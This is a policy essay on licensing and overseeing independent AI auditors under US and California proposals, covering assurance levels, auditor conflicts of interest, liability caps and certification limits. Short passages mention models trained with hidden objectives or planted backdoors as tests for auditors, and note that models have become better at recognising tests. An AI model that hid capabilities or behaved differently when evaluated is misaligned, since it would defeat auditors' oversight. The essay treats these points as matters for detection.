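The FRONTIER Act makes a new Under Secretary responsible for licensing testers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and the Act authorises no money for the office. A new office with few technical staff would probably have to judge applicants by their paperwork.

### California's laws and the White House accord

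California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary state mark of approval. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. Applicants describe their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. These details come from the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

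The law expressly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. Its main legal effect is on lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a triage assistant missed a heart attack, for example, its maker could show the court a favourable audit, but the court could still find the maker negligent.

This may not create much demand. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that companies buy less independent assurance than its value justifies. But the criteria could become useful if another law required audits. Illinois's compliance audits begin on the same day as California's deadline, and an Illinois company could look for an auditor that meets California's criteria if the agency has designated any by then.

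A June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to publish two kinds of standard, one for systems that meet the minimum legal requirements and one for systems that go well beyond them. Technology trade associations opposed that version. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency consults working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know where the tests are weak, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

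The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should place evaluators inside the leading companies and define an adequate audit.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A company could hire the consultants who designed its safeguards to assess them and still say it had used an outside auditor. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign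 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could fill this gap if it had the power to approve assessors.

### Levels of assurance

Even competent auditors reach weaker conclusions when they have to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system, while those at the higher levels take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

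AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

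Suppose a company claims that its filters block 99% of dangerous biology requests. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the version of the model the company provides and assume that customers get the same one. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the company's records of filter failures and interview the staff who handled the failures. An AAL-4 auditor would have to consider whether the company had altered those records, or was running a second version with weaker filters for a favoured customer.

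Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. For AAL-4, auditors would need proof of which software was running on many thousands of chips and that the logs were complete. Secure enclaves could provide some of this proof, but they only partly work at frontier scale. The auditors would also need enough people to closely follow the work of a company that may have thousands of employees and change its systems every day.

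The levels would make the word "audited" more informative. A bank could ask for an AAL-2 report, and an insurer could charge more for AAL-1. But a company could also advertise its level as if it were a safety grade. The level reflects how thorough the audit was, so a dangerous model could have a high level even if the auditor's conclusion was damning.

Somebody must also check that an audit deserves its level. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified in cybersecurity wouldn't automatically be qualified in biology. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation, and the standards would need government approval.

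### Lessons from accountants, laboratories and implants

The model for a body that oversees auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had hidden large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Before the PCAOB existed, American accountants largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's firms.

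The PCAOB registers firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for most of its budget, so it doesn't depend on the accounting firms for funding. Congress also banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of independent directors now does the choosing.

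Registration alone didn't guarantee good work. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that registered auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in almost half of the audits inspected. The inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. An AI regulator should therefore reopen some of each IVO's assessments every year, as well as checking its qualifications when it applies.

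Accredited laboratories are a more encouraging example. When a company wants to sell encryption products to the US government, it pays a private laboratory accredited by NIST to test them against a published standard. NIST and a Canadian agency then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate, so the laboratory that the company pays doesn't make the final decision. This arrangement has caught many faulty products before the government bought them.

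Certifying encryption products works partly because the standard is precise. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for each input and key, but experts can disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone grow a virus. The process also has a drawback that would be worse for AI. Certification can take more than a year, and a software update can invalidate the certificate, so an agency may have to choose between a certified product and a patched one.

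The EU's system of notified bodies failed badly in the case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or examined the business records that could have shown which silicone PIP was buying. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants.

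TÜV Rheinland was an official, qualified assessor, and its checks matched what the law then required. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers. An AI auditor that reads only the documents a developer has prepared could make the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland. The FRONTIER Act's right to see records at any time would help, especially if IVOs used it without notice and compared the company's reports with the raw test logs.

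### Who pays, and who chooses

Independent evaluators usually have contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (CalMatters, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026).

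A ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't solve this problem, because the company can still hire someone else next year. Evaluators also need access to new models to stay relevant, so even one that takes no money from developers has a reason to keep them happy. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, so they can easily become financially dependent on one company.

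The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, addresses independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, though it appears to have disclosed the talks elsewhere.

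The standard also requires assessors to disclose a competitor's ownership stake, but it does not clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

These cases are good evidence of conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. Such conflicts would be fairly easy to address. Some scientific journals ask about competing interests from the previous four years. An American heart association's rules let an expert with ties to a competing company join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt both rules, and a person negotiating for a job at a company should stop evaluating it.

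*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that such rules can't make up for letting developers choose their assessors. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, supports this view. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and auditors under the usual system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher.

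For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers compared two systems in the same industry at the same time. However, they introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A pollution measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

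Developers could pay a fee to a public body, which would assign each one an assessor for a fixed term, perhaps three years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, along with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

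Assignment has drawbacks too. The public body might choose an assessor that knew little about a company's systems, and the company couldn't replace a slow one. A company could reasonably have the right to reject one assigned assessor for stated reasons. This would address a conflict of interest or lack of expertise without letting the company keep rejecting assessors until it got a lenient one.

### Competition and scarce expertise

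Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see the developer's freedom to choose as a strength. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects IVOs to compete on speed, competence and price, and the threat of losing their licences to keep them rigorous. The idea resembles a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

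Competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) could improve tests. An IVO that found a cheaper way to detect hidden capabilities could charge less or do more testing for the same fee. But developers may prefer an IVO that finds fewer problems, and outsiders could easily mistake its leniency for efficiency. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient because bond issuers paid for their own ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals issued higher and less informative ratings.

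The market for IVOs would be much smaller. Probably fewer than ten companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer. If three IVOs shared eight clients equally, an IVO would lose more than a third of its business if one client left. The threat of losing a licence would also be less convincing than King suggests. If the Commerce Department closed one of three IVOs, the other two might not have the staff to take over its clients, so officials would have a reason to tolerate mediocre work.

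Competition would be safer if the regulator could measure the quality of the assessments. Many accredited laboratories already have to analyse test samples whose contents only the organiser knows. A regulator could give IVOs models with planted flaws, such as a backdoor or a concealed skill. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it prompts failed.

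One exercise couldn't rank IVOs precisely. If an IVO found eight of ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%. One exercise could still identify a very poor assessor, and repeated exercises would narrow the interval. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would be evidence only of basic competence.

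Any of these schemes would face a shortage of qualified people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine internal controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. The obvious solution is to combine the two in one team, which the FRONTIER Act would allow through subcontracting.

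Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A two-year ban on assessing a former employer would still let someone who left OpenAI assess Google, although their knowledge of OpenAI might help or hurt a rival. A ban on assessing any developer would avoid this problem but would waste much of the available expertise.

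Governments could also increase the supply of evaluators. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and, together with member states, to support the market through grants and competitions. Public money would be particularly useful in biology, where a team may need laboratory experience as well as knowledge of AI, and only a few companies would pay for its services.

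### Immunity or liability for verifiers

If an IVO approves a company's safeguards and the model then helps someone cause a disaster, the victims may want to sue the IVO as well as the developer. The Great American AI Act draft would have made IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such immunity.

The best argument for immunity is that the possible damages far exceed the fee. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a limited audit is $600,000, and a catastrophe can mean $1 billion in damage, more than 1,600 times as much. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk, and a small nonprofit might refuse to do the audit without insurance. Immunity could also make an IVO more willing to state a clear opinion.

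But complete immunity would protect a careless IVO as well as an unlucky one. The main penalty for bad work would then be losing its licence, which is a weak threat when few other IVOs could replace it. If a developer went bankrupt, its victims might also have nobody else to sue. After PIP went bankrupt, many of the women with its breast implants sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and reached conflicting decisions along the way.

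Limited liability would be a better compromise. The law could cap damages for honest mistakes at an amount that IVOs can insure, such as ten times the audit fee, and set no cap for fraud or gross negligence. Insurers would then have a reason to check how an IVO works. A cap of $6 million on a $600,000 audit would do little to compensate the victims of a disaster, so the developer would have to remain liable for the rest.

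Legislators also have to decide whether an audit should protect the developer from liability. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That would have created strong demand for certificates, especially lenient ones. The final law lets a court weigh the audit with the other evidence, including what the auditor didn't examine.

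### Is certification premature?

UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too young for anyone to certify that a system is safe, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer position. The UK government has meanwhile promoted the industry that would do such work. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which the government published, gives the industry a "vital role" in building confidence in AI. The two positions are compatible because an assessor can provide useful evidence without declaring a system safe.

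Anthropic's view has changed over the same period. In 2024, it expected the law to require some form of outside testing, but thought developers, governments and researchers needed to experiment with it first. By June 2026, Amodei considered the dangers real enough to justify binding tests. Those dangers are a strong reason to require testing, but they don't make the tests more accurate. Some of the evidence since 2024 supports UK AISI's caution. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours, and models have become better at recognising tests.

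Private certification has already begun. According to Desai, an American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint service that certifies AI agents and retests them every quarter. If governments wait for the science to mature before setting standards, customers will have to judge such certificates for themselves in the meantime.

A bad public scheme could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found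 published audits from only 18.

Whether certification is premature depends on what assessors certify. They can already certify that a company followed its own written procedures, as Illinois will require. They can also certify a specific test result, for example that none of 300 attempts got past the filters on a particular version. Accrediting testers is possible now if it starts with basic requirements, such as sound statistics, secure facilities and success at finding planted flaws.

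Current tests fall far short of what would be needed to certify a frontier model as safe for any use. Such a certificate would have to cover attacks nobody has tried, abilities the model may have hidden and tools that customers haven't yet connected to it. For now, a certificate should state the model version, the test, the level of assurance and the expiry date, and the law should forbid companies from advertising it as proof that the model is safe.
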